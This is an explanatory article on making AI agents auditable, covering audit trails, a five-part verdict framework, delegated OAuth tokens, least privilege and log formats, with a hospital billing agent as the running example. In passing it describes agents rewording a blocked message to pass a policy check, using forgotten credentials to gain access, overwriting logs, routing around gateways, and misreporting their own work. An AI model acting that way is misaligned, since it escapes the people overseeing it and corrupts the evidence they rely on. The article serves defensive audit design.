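# How record-keeping, data lineage and access controls decide whether AI agents can be audited

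## What an audit of an agent needs to establish

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as reading files, querying databases, changing entries and sending messages. An audit of an agent examines, after the fact, what the agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who is accountable for it. Auditors have long examined the work of clerks, accountants and ordinary software in the same way, and most of the vocabulary comes from those audits. With ordinary software, an auditor can also read the program to learn what it would have done in a given case. But a model chooses each of an agent's steps while the task is running, so the auditor depends much more on the evidence left behind.

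Suppose a hospital uses an agent for billing. Overnight, the agent opens 40 patient records, changes 12 insurance claims and sends 3 emails to insurers. A week later, a patient complains that the hospital disclosed a diagnosis. Someone then has to find out whether the agent's work that night had anything to do with the complaint.

### How an agent works and who holds the evidence

An agent's decisions come from a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and puts out text. The model cannot open a patient record by itself. It relies on a harness, ordinary software that Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes as scaffolding: a loop, a set of tools, some guardrails, and code that manages what the model reads. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into four steps that repeat until the task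 ends. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory.

In one turn, the billing agent's harness might give the model its instructions, a list of tools and the results so far. The model then asks to look up a claim. The harness passes this request to the claims database and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. Each such request is a tool call. In the hosted agent service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, every tool call has the form execute(name, input) → string, which takes a tool's name and an input and returns text. This format is convenient for engineers but can give auditors little information. If the database replies "update successful", the harness has evidence that the agent asked for a change and that the database accepted it, but the claim's earlier value is lost unless the database keeps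 its own history.

The evidence of one night's work is therefore held in several places. Whoever runs the harness holds the session log, which includes the tool calls and the replies. That may be the provider (the company that supplies the model or the agent product) or the deployer (the organization that puts the agent to work, here the hospital). Either way, the deployer has the logs of its own systems, which record which account opened which patient record, which claims changed and which messages left the mail server. It also has the information needed to interpret those entries, such as the permissions it granted the agent and any privacy requests on a patient's file. Outside services have the rest. For example, only an insurer that receives an email can find out who opened it and where they forwarded it.

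Engineering decisions made for other reasons affect how much of this evidence survives. In Anthropic's early design, the session log, the harness and the environment where the agent ran code shared one container, and when the container failed, the session was lost too. The later design writes each event to an append-only log outside the harness, so a new harness can resume where a crashed one stopped. It also keeps access tokens in a vault. A separate proxy program fetches the right token and calls the outside service, so the harness never handles the token. This is good security, but an auditor who wants to connect a session with the login used at the outside service may also need the proxy's records.

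The session log is distinct from the model's input. A model can process only so much text at once, so harnesses summarize or drop older material and may rearrange events before passing them on. To learn what information the model had when it wrote an email, an auditor needs the text that the harness passed to it at that moment.

### Logs, records and audit trails

The US standards institute NIST defines a log as a record of events in an organization's systems and networks. Software writes logs automatically, often so that engineers can find faults. NIST's glossary has several definitions of *audit log*, including a chronological record of system activities and a record that provides documentary evidence of specific events. A chronological record can still be poor evidence, for instance if many IT staff could have edited it.

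In records management, "record" has a narrower meaning. The field's international standard, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), defines records as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, in the course of business or to meet legal obligations. Under its note on evidence, someone must be able to show that the proof arose in the normal course of business and that it is inviolate and complete. Logging software alone cannot meet this requirement, because someone has to decide which activities need evidence, who is responsible for it, who may see it, how long to keep it and what authority permits its destruction.

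An audit trail is a set of records deliberately linked so that someone can reconstruct a sequence of actions from them. Suppose the hospital's logs show a patient record opened at 02:14, a claim changed at 02:15 and an email sent at 02:16. If all three entries carry the same session number, an auditor can follow the agent from one to the next. Without a shared identifier, the auditor has to match the entries by time, which works badly when several programs are active at once, even if every entry is accurate.

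The decision about what counts as evidence can affect whether material is kept. US federal agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule, but they need no schedule to destroy anything else. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* dates from 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under the guidance, an agency may keep an audit trail of everything its employees do in an AI system without making the trail a federal record. The trail becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. Material that merely sits on a third-party platform such as ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily count as "received" by the agency.

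An agent's trail becomes a record once someone investigates, but the records law does not stop an agency from deleting it before then. An agency can avoid this by deciding beforehand that it needs the trail for legal or business reasons, since the National Archives tells agencies to treat such material as a record. The memo's list of common uses covers research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions, none of which involves software that changes entries in a live system. The Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. The memo does not apply to a private hospital, but the hospital must also decide, before a complaint arrives, whether it needs to keep the trail.

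### The five parts of a verdict

In *Auditable Agents*, a position paper published in April 2026, Nian, Yuan and colleagues try to specify what evidence an audit needs to reach a defensible verdict. Their definitions are proposals, which auditors and other researchers may reject.

The paper distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behavior, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. These definitions make the claim nearly true by construction, and they leave aside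 the ordinary legal sense of "accountable". A hospital may well have to answer for an email its agent sent even if nobody can reconstruct why. But without evidence, the hospital cannot find the part that failed, or clear itself if nothing did.

A verdict, in their notation, has five slots: V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each slot requires its own condition on the evidence.

| Slot | What fills it | Condition on the evidence | The auditor's question |
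|---|---|---|---|
| s | the action under audit | action recoverability | What happened? |
| c | the context in which it took place | lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? |
| ν | "comply" or "violate", under a stated rule | policy checkability | Did the action comply? |
| r | the responsible component or chain | responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? |
| σ | the protection on the supporting record | evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? |

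Nian and colleagues defend this set of conditions by describing how each can fail while the others hold. For example, a log may list every database call but omit the query and the data returned, so the auditor knows the agent accessed the database but not what it did there.

Context is easier to overlook. In the paper's example, the log shows that an agent queried customer records and sent an email, but it leaves out what happened in between. The agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent retried with altered text, and a person approved the second version. Without that history, an auditor would see a routine email and have no reason to ask whether the agent reworded the message to get past the check. The paper acknowledges that such gaps are ambiguous, since a missing approval step could mean that nobody gave approval or that the software failed to record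 it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but the paper leaves the problem open.

Even a log of every action and phase can lack a field needed to check a rule, such as whether a user had approved a call. A log can also fail to show who was responsible. For example, one agent may hand a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. If the log covers only the second agent's call, the auditor can identify the immediate actor but cannot trace the task back to whoever set it. Even when all of this evidence is present, the auditor has little reason to trust it if it is stored in a database table that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace.

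The conditions are less independent than that argument suggests. By the paper's own account, all the others depend on integrity, and checking compliance requires a record of both the action and its context. If the action is missing from the record, compliance usually can't be judged either, whereas a missing approval field can undermine the compliance judgment without affecting the other conditions. A deployer with a limited budget will probably find it more useful to know which conditions depend on which than to know that there are five.

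Nian and colleagues argue informally for five conditions but do not prove that the list is complete. They fold some candidates for a sixth into the existing conditions (timeliness becomes the delay between a violation and its detection) and treat privacy as a constraint on design. Privacy is a bigger difficulty than that classification implies. If the hospital logs the full text of every email so that an auditor can recover the agent's actions, the diagnosis can leak from the log as well as from the emails. They acknowledge that this conflicts with data-minimization rules such as those in the EU's GDPR, but do not work out a mechanism for resolving the conflict.

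One formal definition treats an agent as auditable only relative to a chosen set of rules and minimum scores on several numerical measures, so no agent is auditable in general. For example, the same hospital logs can be ample for checking one rule but useless for checking another. The definition includes no guidance on where to set the minimum scores.

The paper argues that even a deployer focused on preventing harmful actions needs records, because a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action needs a trace, and a human override needs a history. This seems right, and prevention and record-keeping compete less than they might, because software that checks a tool call before it runs can also record the call, the check and the outcome. The paper's evidence is more limited than its argument. It comes from the authors' own tools, tried on open-source projects and in controlled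 tests, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

### When the record cannot decide a rule

The most practical part of the paper concerns the compliance slot, which covers structural policies. These are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Checking such a rule against an audit record has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable (⊥). The outcome is undecidable when the record lacks something the rule depends on, so no auditor could tell from it whether the agent followed the rule.

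The proposition says that if a rule depends on a piece of information missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains. In symbols, slightly simplified, let L be the audit record and π the rule. Let F(π) be the set of fields that π requires, and S(π) the steps of the agent's run whose entries could help to decide π. Let R(s) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from L. Suppose S(π) is not empty. Then:

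If some field f in F(π) is absent from R(s) for every step s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

Deciding π requires every field in F(π) to appear in at least one of the sets R(s). The field f is in F(π) but appears in none of these sets, so π cannot be decided.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It matters because the people who design log formats rarely have in mind the rules that an audit will later check. Suppose the hospital's email log stores sender, recipient, time and message size, and no other record of the emails survives. A rule against sending certain patients' data to insurers depends on whose data each message contained, and the log has no field for that. The hospital cannot tell whether its emails broke the rule, no matter how many emails the log covers. Adding the field would fix the problem only for future emails.

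Methods for auditing incomplete logs predate AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for checking the privacy logs of organizations such as hospitals, where each elementary fact can be true, false or unknown. The algorithm checks the log against a rule and returns a residual rule containing the conditions the log can't settle. When more information arrives, because time has passed or someone has merged in another log, the algorithm runs again on the residual rule.

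They applied it to the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Of the 84 clauses on transmitting health information, they estimated that a machine could settle every condition in 17, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. A person has to judge conditions about purpose and belief. For example, a hospital may pass information to the police if it believes that a death was suspicious, and no program can determine from a log whether the hospital believed that.

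The older work also suggests that the newer proposition needs qualifying, because a rule that is undecidable from one record may be decidable from a larger one. If the insurer still has the email, its copy can supply what the hospital's log left out, but nobody can recover a field that was never recorded and left no trace anywhere. Nian and colleagues expect scattered evidence to be normal, since people copy agents' output into reports and ticketing systems that strip the metadata. They list as an open problem how several parties, each with a partial trace, could reach a joint verdict without giving one of them the whole record.

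The proposition also needs qualifying because what a rule requires can depend on the facts. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a hospital may send a patient's information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. Once the log establishes consent, an auditor doesn't need to know the purpose. The proposition is safe only where every field on the list is indispensable.

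### What the auditor of the billing agent must answer

Insurance claims routinely include diagnoses, so an insurer having received one is little evidence of a violation. At least two HIPAA rules are relevant to the complaint, and they require different evidence.

One is the "minimum necessary" standard. *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a page by the law firm Bricker Graydon, reproduces the rule, which requires an organization to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum needed for the purpose. The US health department, HHS, lists exceptions, such as disclosures the patient authorized, and expects each organization to write policies suited to its own practices. An auditor therefore needs the hospital's policy as it stood that night and must judge the purpose of each email, so the standard is largely outside the machine-checkable rules that the proposition covers.

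The other rule comes much closer to one a program could check. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a hospital to agree when a patient asks it not to tell a health plan about care that the patient, or someone else on the patient's behalf, has paid for in full. This applies to disclosures that are for payment or health care operations and that no other law requires. The restriction can end later, for instance if the patient asks in writing, so the status on file today may differ from the status on the night in question.

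An auditor who takes up the complaint would have to answer at least the following:

- Which 40 records did the agent open, what did it read in each, and was the complaining patient's among them?
- What did the 12 claims contain before and after the changes?
- What did the 3 emails and any attachments contain, and which addresses received them?
- Did the agent attempt anything else that night, such as a message that a check blocked, and did any member of staff approve a step?
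- From which file or database did the diagnosis come, and what had the model read when it wrote the emails?
- Who set the agent its task, which login did it use, and could another person or program have used the same login?
- Was a restriction in force for this patient on that night, and what did the hospital's own policy allow?
- Could anyone have altered or deleted entries in the week before the complaint?
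- Do the logs still exist, and can the hospital obtain the ones that the provider and the insurers hold?
- Could the diagnosis have got out by a route that none of these logs covers, such as a phone call, an employee or a different agent?

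## Identity and access: who acted, and on whose authority

Every entry in the hospital's claims database log records the name of the account used to make the change. Whether an auditor can trace that account to a particular agent, or to the person who set it to work, depends on choices the hospital made before the agent ran.

### How a name gets into a log

Someone creates an account on the claims database and issues a credential for it, such as a password, a cryptographic key or an access token (a string that a program sends instead of a password). When the billing agent requests a change to a claim at 02:15, the harness or a proxy attaches the credential to the request. The database checks the credential and looks up the account it belongs to (authentication), then checks whether that account may change claims (authorization). If both checks succeed, the database makes the change and logs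 the time, the account and the action.

A log entry can identify who acted only as reliably as the credential it records. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out that a fixed key for a software service does not prove identity, because anyone who has the key can use it. People often leave such keys in configuration files and even logs. One remedy is a token that works only if the caller also proves that it holds a particular private key, so a stolen copy of the token is useless by itself.

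### Four ways to give an agent a login

Suppose that a billing supervisor, M. Jones, starts the agent before going home. Here is how the same change to a claim might appear in the log under four arrangements:

```
1  02:15:07  user=mjones        update claim 88213
2  02:15:07  user=svc-billing   update claim 88213
3  02:15:07  user=claims-agent  update claim 88213
4  02:15:07  user=mjones  actor=claims-agent  run=7f3a
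             scope=claims.write  update claim 88213
```

In entry 1, the agent uses Jones's own login. NIST's post describes this as already common, both when people give agents their passwords and when they run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The entry would look the same if Jones had changed the claim by hand, so an auditor can conclude only that someone or something with Jones's credential made the change. This can be worse than having no name, because the entry points to a person who may not have made the change. Agents that operate a browser or desktop are especially hard to tell apart from their users, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards.

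Entry 2 comes from a service account, which is a login for software. This suggests that a program made the change, unless someone in IT also uses the login. If several programs share the account, the entry does not show which one acted.

Entry 3 identifies one agent. South's white paper describes this as the most likely arrangement for companies in the near term, with a token that also lists the agent's model, provider and version. The version is useful because "claims-agent" may run on a different model in June than in March. But the entry no longer names Jones, so if five supervisors can give the agent work, the auditor cannot tell which one asked for this change.

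An agent's separate identity must also be traceable to a person or organization. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, has allowed any client program to register itself and receive an identifier. South's white paper warns that this produces many clients with no link to a real developer or organization.

Entry 4 comes from a short-lived token that identifies both Jones and the agent. The auditor can conclude that the agent acted during run 7f3a with authority derived from Jones, and that this authority covered changing claims. The entry does not show that Jones wanted this particular claim changed.

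### Three agents behind one account

Suppose the hospital chose a shared service account because it takes the least work to set up. Three agents make up what the staff call "the billing agent". One reads patient records and picks billing codes, one corrects claims, and one writes to insurers. All three log in as svc-billing, so everything they did that night appears in the logs under the same account.

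The auditor can see that svc-billing opened the complaining patient's record at 02:14 and sent an email at 02:16. The logs fit three explanations. The email agent may have opened the record itself, the coding agent may have opened it for a good reason and passed the diagnosis along, or the two events may have been unrelated.

When a hospital's three AI agents share one account, an auditor can't tell which agent read a patient's record. That makes it hard to apply the "minimum necessary" standard, which depends on the purpose of the access. The coding agent needs to read diagnoses, but the email agent may have no reason to. If different supervisors run the agents, the auditor also can't tell who assigned the task. And the hospital can't suspend one agent's access without stopping all three.

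Other evidence might show which agent acted. If each agent runs on its own machine, the network address may be enough. If all three session logs survive, the auditor can try to match them to the database entries by time. Neither method helps much if a staff member also knew the password.

The shared account also needs every permission that any of the three agents needs. The email agent can therefore change claims, though nobody intended it to, so the auditor can't use its job description to rule it out as the source of a change.

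### Horizon: changes under the branch's name

The UK Post Office ran its branch accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon system and prosecuted many sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, over shortfalls that Horizon showed. The prosecutions relied on the assumption that an entry in a branch's accounts came from the branch.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found this assumption unsafe in the High Court judgment *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*. Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch data remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. A Fujitsu witness had first said that inserted transactions would be recognizable by a counter number higher than that of any real counter in a branch. But Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that support staff also went in through the branch's own counter. Fujitsu then accepted that this was possible in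 the older version of Horizon, where a transaction inserted that way looked like one the branch had entered itself.

According to the judgment, until July 2015 Fujitsu's logs of its own staff on the newer version recorded when privileged users logged on and off, but not what they did in between. From these logs, an auditor could tell that someone with the power to change a branch's accounts had been connected, but not whether they had changed them.

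The later public inquiry, under Sir Wyn Williams, examined a 2014 briefing in which the accountancy firm Deloitte told the Post Office that some Fujitsu administrators had database privileges that would let them delete or replace transactions. In 2015, the Post Office was still saying publicly that nobody could edit the transactions that branches had recorded.

Horizon involved people and ordinary software, but the same problem arises in the first arrangement above. An auditor who finds an entry under Jones's name needs a list of every person and program that could write under that name, including the supplier's staff. Without it, the hospital could easily blame Jones for something the agent did, or the agent for something an administrator did.

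### Tokens that name the person and the agent

Delegated tokens are an attempt to identify, in the audit evidence, both the agent that acted and the person who authorized it. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. OAuth is behind the screens that ask whether one app may read data in another.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension that engineers usually call RFC 8693. It allows a program to trade one token for another that suits the next step of a task. For the billing agent, an exchange would go like this:

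1. Supervisor Jones logs in, and the hospital's authorization server (the program that issues tokens) issues a token for Jones.
2. The harness sends the server Jones's token as the "subject token" and the agent's own token as the "actor token". It also names the service and the permissions it wants.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the hospital's policy. A field called "may_act" in Jones's token can state which agent is allowed to act for Jones.
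4. The server returns a new token, usually with a short life. One example in the standard expires after 60 seconds.
5. The harness presents the new token to the claims database.

The main contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "sub": "mjones",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" },
  "aud": "claims-database",
  "scope": "claims.write",
  "exp": 1796437800
}
```

Here "sub" is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" is the party acting now. The other fields give the service that should accept the token, the permission it grants and when it expires.

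But the actor token is optional. If the harness sends only Jones's token, the new token identifies only Jones. This is impersonation under the standard, and the service that receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from Jones. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both parties. A hospital can therefore adopt RFC 8693 and still have entry 1 in its logs.

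*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes fuller evidence in the form of three tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. The user signs the delegation token, so a service can check that the user granted that authority to the agent.

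They give a medical example of why an agent's limits belong in its token. A text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal gives it access to everything the doctor can see, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that it did not use all the available information. If the agent had carried a token listing its limits, the portal could have requested a human review.

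A detailed token helps an auditor only if the log records the names in it. If the claims database saves only the "sub" field, the log won't show the agent. Older systems may not accept such tokens. South's white paper suggests placing a gateway in front of them that reads the detailed token and swaps it for the simple key the old system expects. This is practical, but the old system's log will then show only the key, so the hospital has to keep the gateway's log too.

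*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, observes that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that authority passes only one step, from one program to one service. But agents often work long after the person has left. The review argues that developers who use OAuth unmodified end up replaying the user's token or issuing broad, permanent keys.

Another OpenID standard, CIBA, lets an agent send an approval request to a person's phone and continue with other work while it waits. The process also leaves a record of the decision. But people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading, and NIST's post compares this problem to attacks that bombard a user with login prompts until the user gives in. A log entry that reads "approved by mjones" is weak evidence of authority if Jones approved 60 requests that evening.

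### When agents call other agents

Suppose now that the claims agent asks the email agent to write to an insurer. RFC 8693 can represent this by placing one "act" field inside another:

```
"sub": "mjones",
"act": { "sub": "email-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" } }
```

The token nests earlier actors inside the current one. Read from the inside out, it shows that Jones's authority went to the claims agent and then to the email agent.

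Under the standard, RFC 8693, services must ignore the earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request, because those names are "informational only". A request can therefore succeed even if the history is incomplete, and nobody is likely to notice before an audit. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain of actors over several exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, some of which disclose only part of the chain to the receiving service. A related draft from the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, identifies the same gap for agents that call tools and other agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that there is no consistent way to represent the acting party across different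 kinds of token.

In practice the chain can break much more simply. If the claims agent sends the email agent an ordinary message and the email agent uses its own permanent key, the mail server has no record of Jones or the claims agent. The chain can also break if the email agent passes the request to an insurer's agent, because the insurer has no reason to trust the hospital's authorization server.

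Each agent should also pass on less authority than it received. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a login standard, would require services to validate the whole chain of delegation and would forbid agents to pass on more permission than they hold. South's white paper describes two ways to narrow permissions. An agent can ask a central server for a weaker token at each step, which takes time but gives the hospital one place to set policy and cancel access. With some newer token formats, an agent can make the weaker token without contacting the issuer, but if Jones then withdraws the first agent's authority, there is no clear way to cancel the tokens further down the chain immediately.

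*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes keeping the history in separate audit records as well as in the token. Each participant would record its own part under a shared trace number. A delegation record would show who gave authority to whom, for what and until when, and a further record would mark every later change in permission. An auditor could then reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment of the night. The draft acknowledges that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. It also raises a privacy problem, because a full chain shows outsiders who took part in the hospital's work. Replacing the names with a code at the hospital's boundary would help, though an auditor elsewhere would then need the hospital to decode it.

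Even a perfect chain of authority is mainly evidence of who was allowed to act. Nian and colleagues note that work on delegation addresses this question, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved. If the coding agent misread a record and the email agent relied on that misreading, the chain of authority may not include the coding agent.

Most work on agent identity and authorization is still at the draft stage. In a February NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to identify agents, represent authority to act on someone's behalf, and tie an agent's actions to a human's authorization. They limited the planned project to agents inside organizations, excluding external agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal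 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The OpenID Foundation's agent identity group answered a parallel NIST request in *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting tokens in September. In October it published the second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments but still describes the project as under consideration. A hospital that deploys agents now can use RFC 8693, but for longer delegation chains it has to choose among proposals or write its own rules.

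### Narrow permissions as evidence

Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions it needs. They usually recommend it to prevent misuse, but narrow permissions also help an auditor whose log has gaps, because they limit what could have happened during those gaps.

Let *L* be the set of actions in the log, *A* the actions that a login really performed and *P* the actions that its permissions allowed. If the log entries are genuine and the system enforced the permissions, then:

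L ⊆ A ⊆ P

Any action missing from the log must lie in *P* but outside *L*. The smaller *P* is, the less the auditor has to worry about.

Suppose the hospital holds 200,000 patient records and has lost the access log for that night. If the svc-billing login could open any record, the auditor cannot rule out that an agent read the complaining patient's record. If the login could open only the 40 records on that night's work list, and this patient was not on the list, the auditor can rule out access through that login without the log. The hospital must have kept the list and the permission settings as they stood that night.

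Software also has to enforce the limit. Telling the agent in its prompt to open only the records on the list does not reduce *P*, because the agent may misread or ignore the instruction. South and colleagues therefore recommend machine-readable rules about which resources an agent can use, which a language model helps draft and a person approves. Such rules can also be kept under version control, which would let the auditor look up the settings in force on the relevant date.

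Under RFC 8693, a request that lists several permissions and several services covers every combination. If the harness requests "read" and "write" for both the patient records and the claims database, it is requesting write access to patient records, even if the agent only needs to read them. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. With a limit of three emails, an auditor could rule out a fourth sent under that credential, even without a mail log.

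None of this restricts what an agent does within its permissions. If the email agent may write to insurers and read diagnoses, *P* includes the disclosure the patient complained about. Setting *P* is also hard when nobody can predict which steps an agent will need. Booth and colleagues put this problem to the public as an open question. The limit also applies to only one login at a time. NIST's post warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Its own login's permissions would then no longer show everything it could access.

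### What the NSA could not establish about Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied classified files and gave some of them to journalists in 2013. Officials knew who was responsible because Snowden came forward, but they had much more trouble working out which files he had copied.

In December 2013, officials told The New York Times that they might never know everything Edward Snowden took, partly because the NSA site in Hawaii where he worked lacked newer software for monitoring where employees went on the network. The following June, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told The Washington Post that Snowden had apparently looked at much that he did not copy. The House intelligence committee's 2016 review still said that he had removed 1.5 million documents. These public statements leave real doubt about the number, partly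 because opening a document and taking it are different events, and an investigator needs evidence of both.

Because of this uncertainty, the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, according to the committee, while the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small subset. The committee also found that Snowden had used his access as a systems administrator to search his colleagues' personal drives. If his access had been narrower, fewer documents could have been compromised, regardless of what the logs had missed.

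The NSA's records of who held such rights were also poor. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had kept its original count of privileged users in a manually updated spreadsheet and no longer had the spreadsheet. The agency therefore could not show how far it had cut their number since the leak. It also had not fully deployed technology to oversee what those users did.

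Shared credentials made it harder to tell what Snowden had done. In a February 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA reported that a civilian employee had entered a password at Snowden's terminal so that Snowden could see material his own account could not reach. The agency said Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge. A few weeks earlier, Snowden had denied stealing any passwords. If the memo is right, some entries under the employee's name may record what Snowden did, and the limits on Snowden's own account do not show how much he could read.

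## Recording what an agent did

Suppose the hospital has given each agent its own login, and every entry names both the agent and supervisor Jones. The auditor then knows who acted, but how much the auditor can learn about what was done depends on which program wrote the entry and how much that program copied into it.

### Four places to record an action

When the billing agent emails an insurer, the request goes from the model to the harness and then to the mail server. Some deployers add a gateway, a program between the harness and the tools that checks each call. Software at any of these points can write a log entry, and the model can also describe its own work in text.

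| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | the steps and purposes that the model reports | steps that the model leaves out or gets wrong | Yes, because the model writes it |
| The harness | the text the model read, its output, its tool calls, retries and approvals | what happened after a request left, and anything the agent did by another route | Sometimes, if the agent can run code where the harness keeps its log |
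| A gateway | each request that passes through, the policy check and the reply | the instructions behind a request, and calls that take another route | Only by going around the gateway or wording a request to pass its checks |
| The system acted on | the change that took effect and the login behind it | the purpose, and attempts that failed earlier | Only through the permissions the agent holds |

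The model's own account is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. If the agent finishes its work by writing "I corrected 12 claims and sent 3 emails", busy staff may read nothing else. If an auditor questions the agent a week later, the model composes a new answer using only the text that the harness saved and supplies again. The account is still useful for comparison with other records, and someone should investigate if it lists 3 emails but the mail server sent 4.

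The harness log usually covers the most, including failed attempts and the text the model read. But it records requests and replies, which can differ from what happened. Suppose the harness sends the claims database a request to add $200 to a claim and gets no reply within ten seconds. It logs a timeout and resends the request. If the database was slow and carried out both requests, the claim has gone up by $400, and an auditor needs the database's own history to discover this.

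Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own records can be useful but can't by themselves give an outsider evidence that nobody can later deny. In their design, each tool or service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports having sent.

How much an agent can influence the harness log depends on the setup. If the log is a file in the environment where the agent runs commands, the agent could overwrite it, perhaps just while clearing disk space. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings from a scan of six open-source agent projects, 64% of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings do not measure log quality, but a tool that runs whatever command the model writes can probably reach a log file too.

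If a hospital can record an agent's actions at only two points, the best pair is probably the harness and the systems the agent acts on. The harness records the context and the failed attempts, the other systems record the effects, and the auditor can check the two sets of records against each other.

### What an entry needs to contain

A usable entry for one of the billing agent's emails might look like this:

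```
time        2026-12-01T02:16:22Z
run, step   7f3a, 58
actor       email-agent 2.3, for mjones
model       exact release identifier
prompt      billing-instructions v18
input       stored copy 5520 (text the model had read)
call        mail.send
arguments   to=claims@insurer.example, body=stored copy 5521
approval    none (rule 12 required none)
attempt     2 (rule 9 blocked attempt 1)
result      accepted by mail server, message 88c1
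```

The arguments are what the agent asked the tool to do, and the result is what the tool returned. When the agent reads a patient record, the result is the patient data or a pointer to a stored copy.

The entry records the version of the prompt as well as the model, because hospital staff may edit the prompt. If the auditor finds a fault, they can use the versions to help identify which other nights it could have affected.

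An approval field should record who gave approval, when, and the exact text they approved. Otherwise the agent might change the email after Jones approves a draft, and the log would not show the change. The auditor can see from the attempt number that the agent had already tried to send something and that a rule had stopped it.

Several groups have tried to standardize these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for the data that engineers use to monitor software. Its conventions for generative AI divide a run into "spans", each a timed operation such as one model call or one tool call. They define fields for the agent, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, and the tool. Fields for tool arguments, tool results and message text are off by default because their contents can be sensitive and very large. A hospital that keeps the defaults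 may therefore learn that its agent called the patient database 40 times, and how long each call took, but not what the agent read.

The other two formats are proposals that individuals submitted to the IETF, and neither is a standard. The first version of each expired in autumn 2026.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes eleven mandatory fields for every record, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action, its outcome and a link to the previous record. The seven types of action are tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle event (such as the start of a session). An outcome can be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. If the agent crashes, the software has to insert an error record when it resumes, so an auditor can distinguish a gap in the records from a period when the agent was idle.

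Some of what the billing audit needs is optional or absent in this draft. The model's identifier and a field for human overrides are both optional. The draft has no dedicated field for the person whose authority the agent is using, so a record could name the email agent and leave out Jones. A retry would appear as another tool call, with no dedicated field linking it to the first attempt.

The larger problem is that the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, for privacy. The records hold a hash instead, a short fingerprint that software computes from the data. If the hospital finds a copy of the agent's original request to the mail server, an auditor can hash the copy and check that it matches. The insurer's copy of the email may not match, because mail servers add headers and change formatting, and a single altered character changes the hash. If no copy survives, the auditor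 can't recover what the agent sent from the hash.

Hashing also protects privacy less than it may appear to. If a tool's response was only a diagnosis code, someone could hash every code in the catalog to find the match. The draft tells organizations to look for personal data in records "even in hashed form". It allows a deployer to keep the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by record number. The hospital would need this second system to investigate the complaint.

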